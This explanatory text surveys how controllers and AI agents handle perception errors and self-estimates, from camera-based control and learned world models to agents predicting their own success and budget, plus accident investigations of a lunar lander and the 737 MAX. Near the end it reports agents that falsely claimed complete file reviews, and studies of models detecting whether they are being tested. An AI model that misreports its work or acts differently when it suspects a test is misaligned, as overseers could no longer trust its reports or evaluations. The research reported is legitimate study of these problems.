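1. Train a perception map that turns each image into a position, and record its largest error on the training images, *R*₀.
2. Collect more images at known positions within a radius *r* of each training point. The steepest change in error per unit of distance is the estimate of *S*.
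3. Add a margin, because the steepest change may lie between two samples. For positions in a plane, halving the gap between samples takes four times as many images.
4. Choose the controller with the lowest cost among those that satisfy

*G* ≤ (1 − *d*/*r*)/(*S* + *R*₀/*r*).

Here *d* is the farthest the system would get from its training points with perfect perception. If *r* is 1 metre, *d* is 0.2, *R*₀ is 0.05 and *S* is 0.5, then *G* can be at most 1.45. With a more ambitious path, for which *d* is 0.6, the limit is 0.73. A controller with a *G* of 1.2 on the first path stays within 0.65 metres of the training points, and its perception error stays below 0.375 metres. (The paper's formula for the error limit leaves out a factor of *S* that its own proof implies. These figures include it.)

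Dean and colleagues tested the method on a white circle moving across a black background and on a car with a dashboard camera in the CARLA driving simulator. Both moved as a point mass with known linear dynamics and followed a repeating path. They tested the car with two kinds of perception, a neural network trained on about 30,000 images and a system that matched visual features against a database of about 200 images with known positions. In all three cases, the error grew with distance from the training data roughly as the method assumes.

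They compared their controller with a standard LQG controller and with one that minimises the worst-case deviation when sensor errors have a fixed limit. Over 200 runs, both alternatives drove the system away from its training data until perception failed, while their controller kept it close to that data. The worst-case controller failed even though it allowed for large errors, because it did not account for errors that grow as the system moves away from its training data.

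The tests used exact dynamics, so they do not show how well the method works when its model of the car is wrong. The guarantee also depends on a maximum estimated from samples. Dean and colleagues warn that the bootstrap, a common way to judge an estimate by resampling the data, is generally unreliable for a maximum. Another measure of extreme error would need billions of samples to support a reliability of 99.999 per cent.

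### Accuracy in normal conditions and robustness in abnormal ones

Rain can make a camera less accurate everywhere at once, including in places that the training images cover well. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, studied filters designed with sensor noise measured only in normal conditions. They judged each filter by its mean squared error in those conditions and by its sensitivity, which is how fast that error rises as the variance of the sensor noise increases. They proved that, among filters with the best trade-off between the two, any filter with lower error has higher sensitivity. Of these filters, the Kalman filter has the lowest error and the highest sensitivity.

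The earlier worked case with one state and a noisy sensor shows why. If the filter gives each reading a weight *K*, each extra unit of sensor variance adds *K*/(2 − *K*) to the error variance. A large *K* suits a good sensor, but it also lets in more noise when the sensor gets worse.

| Weight *K* on each reading | Cost if the sensor variance is 1 | Cost if it is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 (Kalman filter designed for 1) | 2.24 | 13.0 |
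| 0.30 | 2.76 | 6.99 |
| 0.18 (Kalman filter designed for 25) | 3.76 | 6.14 |

The formulas of Al Makdah and colleagues imply that every filter that achieves the best trade-off is a Kalman filter designed for more sensor noise than was measured. This resembles the underweighting of measurements in the Space Shuttle's filter.

They then simulated a vehicle that used camera-based positions to follow a path. The sensor variance was 0.1 in normal conditions and 2.5 in abnormal ones. With the Kalman filter, the vehicle followed its path more closely in normal conditions, and with the robust filter it did so in abnormal ones. The settings in the paper imply these standard deviations for the error in estimated position along each axis:

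| Filter | Weight on each position reading | Normal conditions | Abnormal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman | 0.82 | 0.29 | 1.35 |
| Robust | 0.46 | 0.58 | 1.11 |

The robust filter doubles the error in normal conditions and reduces it by 18 per cent in abnormal ones. Its overall mean squared error is lower than the Kalman filter's only if conditions are abnormal more than about 30 per cent of the time. Its design corresponds to a sensor variance of about 3.4, fairly close to the 2.5 used in the test. The Kalman filter would have done better if the variance had stayed below about 0.8, which is eight times the normal value.

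The trade-off also appeared with more realistic errors. Al Makdah and colleagues tested six filters on perception errors from CARLA in clear and rainy weather. These errors did not follow a normal distribution. The filter that was most accurate in clear weather was also the one whose error grew by the largest proportion in rain. In simulations of the whole control loop, they found the same trade-off curve whether they adjusted the filter, the feedback rule or both. They did not prove that this always happens.

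These filters all have fixed weights, so they cannot adapt to the weather. In the vehicle example, the Kalman filter's squared surprises would average about 12 times their expected size in abnormal conditions, and the consistency test described earlier would soon detect this. A filter that then raised its assumed noise could avoid much of the trade-off, provided the bad conditions lasted longer than the time needed to detect them.

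### Choosing a path with a better view

A vehicle can sometimes reduce its perception error by taking a different route. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that accounts for this when planning. A pretrained vision network and a smaller trained one reduce each image to a few numbers that depend almost linearly on the vehicle's state. The researchers then use images with known states to fit a limit on the remaining error at each place. An optimiser chooses the path and the feedback together, keeping all the states that errors within these limits could produce, called the "tube", clear of obstacles. It also penalises wide tubes, which favours places where images give more accurate state estimates.

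In the simplest test, a point must travel between two places that are both at horizontal position *p* = 0. Its sensor can be wrong by up to 0.02(*p* − 2)², which is 0.08 at the start and the goal and zero at *p* = 2. The controller makes a detour towards the accurate region before it heads for the goal, which a certainty-equivalent planner has no reason to do.

Leeman and colleagues compared three controllers on this task and three others, with 50 simulated runs from each of 15 starting states. The table gives the percentage of runs that violated a constraint.

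| Task | VISION-SLS | Certainty equivalence | Seeks information but keeps no safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point with a position-dependent sensor | 0 | 9.87 | 12.27 |
| Car in a car park with part of the view hidden | 1.6 | 6.53 | 55.87 |
| Quadrotor with its own camera | 0 | 0 | 92.8 |
| Humanoid robot doing a backflip, without a camera | 0 | 0 | 98 |

The controller that sought information without a margin did worst on every task, so better information did not make up for planning too close to the limits. Certainty equivalence did as well as VISION-SLS on two tasks. For the humanoid, the sensor's error limit was the same everywhere. A detour could not improve the readings, and the two methods produced the same plan. (At one point, the paper's text describes the certainty-equivalent quadrotor as hitting obstacles, which contradicts these figures.)

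In theory, the controller cannot violate a constraint if the stated error limits hold. These limits must cover both the camera's error and the error from treating nonlinear dynamics as linear, but the code left out the linearization error in every test. In the car park, the fitted limit on the camera's error covered 91.4 per cent of 500 random test states with 50 calibration images and 99 per cent with 500, with no further improvement at 1,500. The tests therefore did not meet the conditions of the proof, and about 12 of the 750 car runs violated a constraint.

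The method nevertheless failed less often than one might expect from the coverage figure. If the camera's error had an independent 1 per cent chance of exceeding its limit at each of the 30 steps, it would exceed the limit at least once in about 26 per cent of runs. Most such errors would then have been harmless, which is plausible because worst-case tubes tend to be wider than necessary. The zeros in the table support a low failure rate on those tasks but do not confirm the guarantee. Even 750 fully independent runs without a violation would be compatible with a true rate of 0.4 per cent, and these runs were not fully independent because they shared 15 starting states.

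Leeman and colleagues also tested the controller on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, in an office. They trained its perception on 1,096 images taken in varying light and used one constant error limit, which covered 99.8 per cent of the errors along the route. In all three runs, the robot stayed inside its computed tube and avoided the furniture. This shows that the method can run on real hardware with a real camera. Three runs give little evidence of reliability, since a robot that failed half the time would still complete all three one time in eight. The researchers did not report runs with another controller or with deliberately worse perception, so the test does not measure how perception error affects the number of collisions on a physical robot.

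### Which prediction errors change a plan

A planner that uses a learned model of its environment needs accurate predictions of the conditions that affect its choices. Developers usually judge such models by their average error across all their predictions. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tests whether this average indicates how well a planner that uses the model will perform.

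The researchers built a small grid world in which an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Six variables matter to the task: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent has the key, and whether the door is open. Six others, such as a colour and the positions of two moving distractors, have no effect on it. They created 48 models by adding different amounts of random noise to the true rules, separately for the relevant and the irrelevant variables. With every model, the same planner compared all sequences of four moves, carried out the first move of the best one, and planned again from the true state.

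The main comparison is between two models with almost the same total squared error. One had an error of 0.151, all in irrelevant variables, and its planner reached the goal in 97 per cent of 300 episodes. The other had an error of 0.152, mostly in relevant variables, and its planner succeeded in 37 per cent. A third model had about 12 times as much error, all in irrelevant variables, and its planner also succeeded in 97 per cent.

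Across the 48 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.32 for total error and −0.98 for error in the relevant variables alone. (A value of −1 would mean that more error always went with less success.) Part of this result follows from the design, because the planner never read the irrelevant variables, so errors in them could not affect its decisions. The experiment shows how badly the usual average can rank models when it includes variables the planner doesn't use.

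The same error can also matter for one task and not for another. In a second task, the colour determined which of two places was the goal and which was a hazard. One model had noise in its prediction of the colour. Another had slightly more total error, because of noise in a variable that was irrelevant to both tasks. Agents using either model had a 97 per cent success rate on the original task. On the second task, the agent using the model with the noisy colour had an 82 per cent success rate and walked into the hazard in 35 of 240 episodes, while the other agent's success rate was still 97 per cent.

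### Measured error growth and the worst-case formula

Small errors in relevant variables did no harm, because the planner rounded each predicted position to the nearest cell. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ per step, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of about 2σ after four predicted steps. The planner then reads the wrong cell if the accumulated error in a coordinate exceeds half a cell. The middle column below gives the approximate chance of this, calculated from the noise level.

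| Noise per step (cells) | Chance of a wrong cell after four steps | Episodes that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 97% |
| 0.15 | 10% | 93% |
| 0.20 | 21% | 85% |
| 0.25 | 32% | 69% |
| 0.30 | 40% | 46% |
| 0.35 | 48% | 37% |

When a planner looks further ahead, errors have more chances to cross a cell boundary. Wang and colleagues tested planners that looked one, two or four steps ahead and found that noise in relevant variables did more damage the deeper the planner searched. Noise in irrelevant variables did no damage at any depth.

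Their ten-step predictions can also be compared directly with the compounding recursion. In this world, an existing error in a yes-or-no variable stays about the same size from one step to the next, so the growth factor *L* is 1. If each step added an error of size σ in the same direction, the squared error averaged over ten steps would be 38.5σ², compared with 5.5σ² if the new errors were independent. The measured averages for four such variables were between 5.3σ² and 5.8σ². The worst-case formula overstated the squared error about sevenfold because the added noise was random and partly cancelled.

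The researchers repeated the test with noise that carried over from one step to the next, because persistent errors should be closer to the worst case. At a noise level of 0.35, success was highest, at 51 per cent, when the correlation between successive errors was 0.9, compared with 29 per cent for a correlation of 0.5 and 33 per cent for independent noise. Wang and colleagues attribute this to replanning from the true state, which partly compensates for a lasting offset. The recursion does not include this replanning.

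For learned models, the formula can also mislead in the other direction if an engineer takes ε, the limit on the one-step error, from an average over the training data. Wang and colleagues trained a network on 12,000 random moves, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. The network's average error was small for every variable, but at pickup it predicted 0.19 for carrying the key, below the 0.5 needed to open the door. The door therefore stayed shut in every plan, and the agent never reached the goal. The relevant one-step error was the one at pickup, which was far larger than the average.

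Results from seven other learned models, trained on a mixture of expert and random moves, show how reliable the new measure is. This table includes four of those models.

| Training | Total error | Error in relevant variables | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variables equally, 20,000 moves | 0.145 | 0.076 | 75% |
| Extra weight on key pickup and door opening, 20,000 moves | 0.128 | 0.043 | 79% |
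| Relevant variables only, 20,000 moves | 0.102 | 0.011 | 4% |
| All variables equally, 12,000 moves | 0.355 | 0.383 | 70% |

The model with the lowest error on both measures led to almost no successes. According to the paper, its imagined sequences drifted away from the situations in its training data. Across the seven models, both measures had a rank correlation of +0.43 with success. The correlation should be negative, because lower error should lead to more success, but seven models are too few for a reliable figure. The strong result for relevant error therefore depends on the models with artificial noise.

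A designer also has to know in advance which variables are relevant. When Wang and colleagues tried to learn this from data, their method gave about 40 per cent of the weight to irrelevant variables, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error did. Including one irrelevant variable weakened the correlation for the 48 noise models from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out relevant variables did no harm in that test, but only because the artificial noise affected all six of them to the same degree.

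Wang and colleagues recommend checking a model's predictions separately at the events that a decision depends on, such as the key pickup. Giving these events extra weight in training cut the errors there to about a third. It also produced the highest success rate among the learned models, 79 per cent compared with 75 per cent for ordinary training. The standard errors were 7 and 3 percentage points respectively, so the difference could be due to chance.

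## Experiments in which language-model agents estimate their own success and budget

The grid-world planner misjudged keys and doors, but a language-model agent also has to estimate facts about itself, such as whether it can do a task and how many more tokens the task will take. Researchers can't measure these facts directly, but they can let the agent attempt the task and compare the outcome with its prediction.

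### Predicting success before starting

Barkan and colleagues gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python tasks and asked how likely they were to solve each one in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The models attempted the tasks in a separate step. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have used it to solve the task before predicting.

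As reported earlier, every model overestimated its success, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Barkan and colleagues measured this ability with AUROC, the pairwise score used in the earlier experiment on detecting tests. Here each pair consists of a task the model solves and one it fails, and guessing again scores 0.5. Greater capability did not reliably improve self-estimates. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to have higher scores, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

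### Nine contracts

In the second experiment, a model was offered nine programming contracts in a row. It estimated its probability of success on each one, then accepted or declined. An accepted contract paid $1 if the code passed its tests and cost $1 if it failed. The model saw the result before the next offer.

The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, adjusting the set slightly for two models released later. They built 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Half of the contracts at each position were therefore solvable, and earlier results did not help predict whether the next task was solvable. A model could still learn from those results that its predictions were too high, and the researchers instructed it to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence.

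If a model accepts a share *a* of the solvable contracts and a share *b* of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract offered is (*a* − *b*)/2 dollars. A model that accepts or declines every contract therefore averages zero profit, while one that accepts all the solvable contracts and no others averages 50 cents. The table shows a hypothetical model with an AUROC of 0.65 and normally distributed confidence.

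| Contracts accepted | Solvable ones accepted | Unsolvable ones accepted | Profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 92% | 2.6 cents |
| 80% | 87% | 72% | 7.4 cents |
| 50% | 61% | 39% | 10.7 cents |
| 20% | 28% | 13% | 7.4 cents |

Profit quadruples when the model accepts 50 per cent of contracts instead of 95 per cent, although it is no better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. It declines more of both kinds, but it first declines the contracts it is least confident about, and most of those are unsolvable.

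By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the offers, and its profit rose although its AUROC did not improve. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, with only slight gains in AUROC. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. No model fully corrected its bias, and average predictions stayed above the true success rate of 50 per cent even after repeated failures.

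Barkan and colleagues tested whether the models' choices were sensible given their predictions. For each level of accumulated profit, they looked for the cut-off probability that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cut-offs matched nearly all of the models' decisions. A cut-off also implies how heavily a model weighs losses. If a model is indifferent between accepting and declining at 70 per cent, then 0.7 times the value of gaining $1 equals 0.3 times the harm of losing $1, so the loss counts about 2.3 times as much as the gain. By this measure, all the models were risk-averse. The researchers conclude that the choices were approximately rational given the stated probabilities, but poor because those probabilities were too high.

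Caution can partly make up for this bias. If the contracts that a model rates at 70 per cent succeed only half the time, a cut-off of 70 per cent maximises its profit. The model's overconfidence and caution cancel out in this case, but they would no longer do so if it became better calibrated and kept the same cut-off.

The evidence that the models act rationally is weaker than it appears. The paper reports that every model's inferred utility rises with profit, as it should for a rational agent, but the formula produces this result for any cut-off between 0 and 100 per cent. A model that accepts almost every contract will fit a low cut-off almost automatically. The models also wrote the probability and the decision in a single line, so they may have produced one to match the other.

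### Estimates during a task

Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents predict their success better once they have started work. They ran ten models on 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each call it estimated its chance of fixing the fault.

All ten models were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on problems they would go on to solve, then fell below its starting value because their confidence also gradually rose on problems they would fail. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure after submitting their work than after the first call.

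Reasoning models did no better than the others. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* reported a similar result for older models that ranked questions by how hard they would find them. Reasoning models ordered 68.3 per cent of pairs correctly and their non-reasoning counterparts 68.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The length of a run can make an agent look better at predicting failure than it is. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested a model with 7 billion parameters on simulated household tasks. The model's AUROC was 0.78 when estimates from all steps were pooled, but before the first step it gave a probability of exactly 0.50 on all 64 tasks. If failing runs last longer, a rule that lowers confidence at every step will score well without using any information about the agent. Barkan and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing estimates made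 after the same number of calls.

Measures that don't rely on the agent's stated confidence also predict failure poorly early in a run. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested three families of uncertainty measures on five models and concluded that early uncertainty cannot predict failure in long tasks. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so early uncertainty may concern an approach that the agent later drops.

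### How much more will the task need?

Lin and colleagues asked agents to forecast the rest of their budget instead of their chance of success. Their method has four steps:

1. An agent carries out a task while the researchers record every turn, its cost and the outcome.
2. For each turn except the last, the researchers show the same model the run so far and a summary of what it has used.
3. The model gives a lower and an upper limit for what the rest of the run will use, or declares that the run can no longer succeed within its budget.
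4. The researchers compare the answer with what the recorded run went on to do.

They replayed recorded runs because asking during a live run would use tokens and so change the quantity being estimated.

The four environments were Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with a budget of 2,500 tokens; Search-R1, a search-based question-answering task with a budget of 3,500 tokens; SWE-bench, with up to 160 turns; and a simulated warehouse business with limits on money, time and storage. A forecast interval scored points only if it contained the amount the run still needed, and narrower intervals scored more. If a run still needed 1,000 tokens, a forecast of 800 to 1,200 scored 0.6, while one of 500 to 1,500 scored nothing because its width equalled the true value.

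The table shows how often the intervals contained the true remainder in runs that succeeded.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 23.1% | 46.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 36.5% | 45.1% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 20.7% | 8.8% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44.3% | 21.4% | 36.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.5% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

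Some of these figures are based on little data. Opus averaged 1.78 turns per Search-R1 question, so its 128 runs produced only about 100 estimates, including those from failed runs.

The direction of the errors is much clearer. The agents tended to forecast too little in all 20 pairings of a model with an environment, and at every stage of the runs. If errors in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all 20 pairings erring low would be about one in a million. The pairings share models and tasks, so the evidence is weaker than that, but a common bias is still by far the most likely explanation.

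A simple formula sometimes forecast resource use as well as the agents did. In the warehouse experiment, the researchers divided the amount used so far by the number of turns taken and assumed the same rate for the remaining turns. The agents usually beat this formula when forecasting storage, especially early in a run, but the formula was often about as accurate when forecasting money.

Lin and colleagues report a weak correlation of about 0.35 between agents' task success and their skill at estimation, but they describe the second measure once as the accuracy of budget intervals and once as the ability to judge whether a run can succeed. They also say the correlation covers 20 pairings, although only 15 have a success rate. Their published scores give 0.44 for the first version and 0.45 for the second. The first depends entirely on Qwen3-235B, which had the lowest success rate in every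 environment and nearly always the least accurate intervals. Without it, the correlation is −0.06, so there is no sign among the other four models that success and accurate budget forecasts go together.

### Stopping a run that will fail

The models were slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged success possible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. On Search-R1, three of the five models never correctly declared success impossible in a failing run.

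Lin and colleagues nevertheless calculated what would happen if a program stopped each run the first time the model called it impossible.

| Model | Failing runs stopped | Tokens saved on failing runs | False alarms, as a share of estimates in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
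| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The overall success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, less than one might expect from the last column. If each estimate had an independent 6.6 per cent chance of a false alarm, about half of all successful ten-turn runs would end early. The false alarms must therefore have been concentrated in a few runs.

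The large savings are harder to reconcile with the late recognition of failure. To save 64 per cent of the tokens on failing runs, GPT-5.2 must often have given its first warning early. Models may have given early warnings and then withdrawn them, but the program acts on the first warning regardless. The averages may also weight the environments differently. Savings were largest in the warehouse and on SWE-bench, and close to zero on Search-R1, where runs are short.

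Whether an agent should stop early depends on how much a completed task is worth. Just under half of GPT-5.2's runs failed. If early stopping lowered its success rate by 4.2 percentage points, the top of the reported range, the expected-cost rule would favour stopping only when a completed task is worth less than the tokens used in about seven failed runs. A completed task would probably be worth more than that if the agent were fixing an important fault. The calculation leaves out the tokens used to ask for an estimate at every turn.

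Training improved the estimates unevenly. On Sokoban, the small model Qwen2.5-7B was initially right 25.5 per cent of the time about whether a run could succeed, and training on worked examples raised this to about 90 per cent. Its intervals for the number of tokens remaining contained the true value 10.5 per cent of the time at first, and 47 per cent after further training by reinforcement learning. The paper's summary presents 47 per cent as a ceiling, but the paper also reports 57 per cent on Search-R1 and 78.5 per cent for warehouse costs. Training the model to give intervals 1,000 tokens wide raised coverage on Sokoban above 90 per cent, but the midpoints were typically wrong by 170 per cent.

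A model can also answer the yes-or-no question accurately and still forecast its budget badly. Two other small models reached 73 and 79 per cent accuracy on Sokoban, but none of their intervals contained the true remainder. When the researchers tested trained models in an environment they had not trained on, the models kept only 17 to 36 per cent of their score. An operator therefore can't assume that a correction to an agent's forecasts for one kind of work will suit another.

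### Judging whether a tool is needed

An agent also has to decide whether it can answer from what it has learned or needs a tool, such as a search engine. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks in two ways. In one test, a model listed the tools it would need but could not use them. In the other, it carried out the task with whatever tools it chose. The researchers could then compare the tools a model said it needed with the tools it used.

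When every part of a task required a tool, all 18 models were at least 96 per cent accurate in their stated judgements. The tasks that required no tool were much harder. This table shows the results for five models on those 398 tasks.

| Model | Correctly stated that no tool was needed | Used no tool | Stated it correctly but used a tool anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.2% | 58.5% | 38.9% |
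| GPT-5.5 | 68.1% | 32.7% | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | 44.7% | 14.5% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.7% | 41.3% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.4% | 52.4% | 7.8% |

GPT-5.5 contradicted its own correct judgement in nearly half of these tasks. GPT-4.1 tended to err the other way. In 32 per cent of the tasks, it wrongly listed a tool as necessary and then managed without one. In the contract experiment, by contrast, stated probabilities and decisions agreed closely. One difference is that the contract models gave both in the same reply, while these models gave their judgement and did the task in separate tests.

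The paper's abstract reports a strong correlation between self-awareness and task success, but in the main results this holds only for tasks that depend on tools. On tasks that needed no tools, the published scores for the 18 models give a correlation of −0.67, so models with better judgement about tools tended to complete fewer of these tasks. The benchmark counts every unnecessary call as an error, but checking a fact with a tool can be sensible when the call uses few resources and a wrong answer would do harm. The scores for GPT-5 also warrant some caution, because the researchers used that model to help build the benchmark.

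### Telling a test from real use

*EvalDetectBench*, from September 2026, is the latest measurement of how well models tell tests from real use. Li and colleagues collected 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones for it. Given pairs of one test transcript and one real one, the best of the 12 models would put about one pair in nine in the wrong order, and the weakest about one in four. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model made the fewest errors.

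A model can rank tests above real conversations well and still mistake many real conversations for tests. In a separate comparison, six models judged real coding conversations and wrongly called them tests in about half of their answers. AUROC doesn't detect this error because it depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same when every score rises by the same amount. An agent that acts on its classification also needs a cut-off, and a badly placed one would make it treat much of its real work as a test.

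A model's answers also depend on which question it is asked. The researchers started with 20 questions, four of them from an earlier study, and chose the best combination of up to five for each model, because using a fixed set could lower a model's AUROC by as much as 0.08. For some groups of test transcripts, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when the researchers asked about the motive behind the conversation, but did so more than 89 per cent of the time when they asked where the conversation came from. This makes it hard to say what the model's estimate was. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, likewise argues that researchers need to specify which aspect of evaluation awareness they measure.

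Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would detect unprompted, which assumes that the models answer honestly. Nobody has tested that assumption. Either way, the scores measure classification error, not behaviour.

### The limits of laboratory evidence

The estimate an agent gives when asked may not be the one that guides its actions, if any single estimate does. Barkan and colleagues found that stated confidence predicted decisions well, but something else, such as recent failures in the conversation, could have caused both. A direct test would change only the estimate, for example by telling some agents their true success rate on similar tasks and comparing their choices with those of agents that weren't told. Researchers have run equivalent tests on cameras and learned world models by adding errors of known size.

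Agents can also misreport facts that require no forecast. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), by the Tara Research Team, tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files. In 67.9 per cent of runs, the agent did not open every assigned file. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, its final report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files, so more than half of all runs ended with a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything. Each agent's transcript recorded which files it had opened, so counting those files is a more reliable way for an operator to check how much work was done than asking the agent.

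The replay method isolates estimation error because the estimate cannot affect the recorded run, but for the same reason it cannot show how an estimate changes the agent's later work. An agent that believes its budget is nearly gone may hurry or skip checks, as happened with a deployed model that misjudged how much of its context window was left.

Most of the tasks were also short. Each contract was a single attempt at a small program, and most models finished a Sokoban puzzle within ten turns. Even the SWE-bench agents in the first study had at most 70 tool calls. These results give little basis for predicting errors in work that lasts days. The bias might grow, as it did for the Claude Sonnet models, or shrink as the agent receives more feedback.

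How much overconfidence reduces an agent's earnings depends on the share of tasks it can solve, which the researchers chose. In the contract experiment, half of the tasks were solvable, so an agent that accepted everything earned nothing. The same agent would have earned 80 cents per contract if 90 per cent had been solvable, so overconfidence would have done little harm, but it would have lost 80 cents per contract if only 10 per cent had been. To apply these results, an operator needs to measure the agent's success rate on its actual work, and to do so again when the model changes, because newer models did not consistently estimate their own success better than older ones.

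## Accident investigations of a lunar lander, an airliner and a self-driving car

Accident investigators start from the damage and work back to the error, whereas experimenters introduce an error and observe what the system does. The accidents in this section destroyed a lunar lander in 2023, killed 346 people in two airliners in 2018 and 2019, and killed a pedestrian in 2018. In each case, a working sensor had registered the relevant condition, but the software ignored the reading, never retrieved it or misinterpreted it.

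### Hakuto-R: a sound altimeter rejected

The Japanese company ispace launched its Hakuto-R Mission 1 lander in December 2022. During the descent, the lander estimated its altitude in two ways. Its software calculated speed and position from accelerations sensed by an inertial unit, and a laser rangefinder measured the distance to the ground. According to a SpaceNews report on a company briefing, the two altitudes had converged before the lander reached the crater where it was due to land.

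ispace (2023) published this sequence for 26 April 2023, in Japanese time:

1. At 00:40, the lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres.
2. On its way to the landing site, it crossed a crater rim with a cliff about 3 kilometres high. The ground below dropped away, and the rangefinder's reading rose sharply.
3. The software found that the reading differed too much from its own estimate. It classed the reading as a sensor fault and ignored the rangefinder from then on.
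4. At about 01:43, the planned landing time, the estimated altitude was zero and the true altitude was about 5 kilometres. The lander was upright and had slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned for touchdown.
5. It continued down at low speed until its fuel ran out, and then fell.

At 1 metre per second, the lander would have needed 83 minutes to descend the remaining 5 kilometres. A free fall from that height on the Moon takes about 79 seconds and ends at 127 metres per second, which fits the impact speed of more than 100 metres per second that SpaceNews reports. SpacePolicyOnline's *Japanese Lunar Lander Hakuto-R M1 Failed Due to Software Error* (2023) reports that amateur radio enthusiasts had already concluded from the lander's signals that it ran out of fuel, and that a NASA orbiter photographed the debris. The explanation of the altitude error comes only from ispace, which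 calls it the most likely one.

The jump at the rim accounts for only about 3 of the 5 kilometres, and ispace's statement does not explain the rest. One possible source is drift in the inertial estimate, which the lander could no longer correct once it stopped using the rangefinder's readings.

Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the rejection rule was meant to protect the control system against a failed sensor. It was based on the assumption that a large, sudden change in measured altitude was more likely to come from a broken instrument than from the ground. This was reasonable for the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, but not for the new site inside Atlas Crater.

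ispace changed the site after completing its critical design review in February 2021. (SpacePolicyOnline dates the change to that month, while Pultarova (2023), in *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater*, places it several months before launch.) The company ran many landing simulations, but they did not adequately represent the terrain along the new approach. The software came from another company, Draper. Ujiie nevertheless accepted the blame for ispace, because ispace had set the requirements.

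Even without a rangefinder, the lander could have detected that its altitude estimate of zero conflicted with its continued descent. If the estimate had been right, a minute of descent at 1 metre per second would have put the lander 60 metres underground. This check would have come very late, and would have helped only if enough fuel remained to land from 5 kilometres.

### Boeing 737 MAX: a faulty sensor obeyed

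Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea about 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft's automatic trim function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), had acted on a wrong estimate. MCAS followed fixed rules written by engineers and contained no learned model, but a learned controller can also act on a wrong estimate.

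The estimate was of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls. When the flaps were up and the measured angle was too high, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time.

*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), found that the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one from the take-off run to the end of the recording. At one point, the left sensor read 18 degrees nose-up and the right one 3 degrees nose-down. The aircraft also used these angles to correct its speed and altitude readings, so the error affected those too. Just after take-off, the captain's display showed 164 knots and the first officer's 173. Half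 a minute later, they showed altitudes of 340 and 570 feet. A stall warning shook the captain's control column for most of the flight.

The flaps were fully up at 23:22:33 UTC, and automatic trim then pushed the nose down for about 10 seconds. The crew extended the flaps again, and MCAS was inactive until they retracted them. The voice recorder captured no discussion of this second retraction. From 23:25:27 until the recording ended six and a half minutes later, KNKT's log contains 26 automatic nose-down commands, about one every 15 seconds.

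The crew countered the first 21 of these commands with nose-up trim, which kept the aircraft under control. Meanwhile, the first officer was searching for and reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed, a symptom of the fault. At 23:30:48, the captain asked him to take over but did not mention how much trim the aircraft needed. The stabiliser was at 5.4 units before the next command (lower numbers mean more nose-down trim).

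| Start of automatic trim (UTC) | Nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim in reply | Stabiliser position after the automatic trim | First officer's pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 units | not given |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 5 s | 2.9 units | 65 lb |
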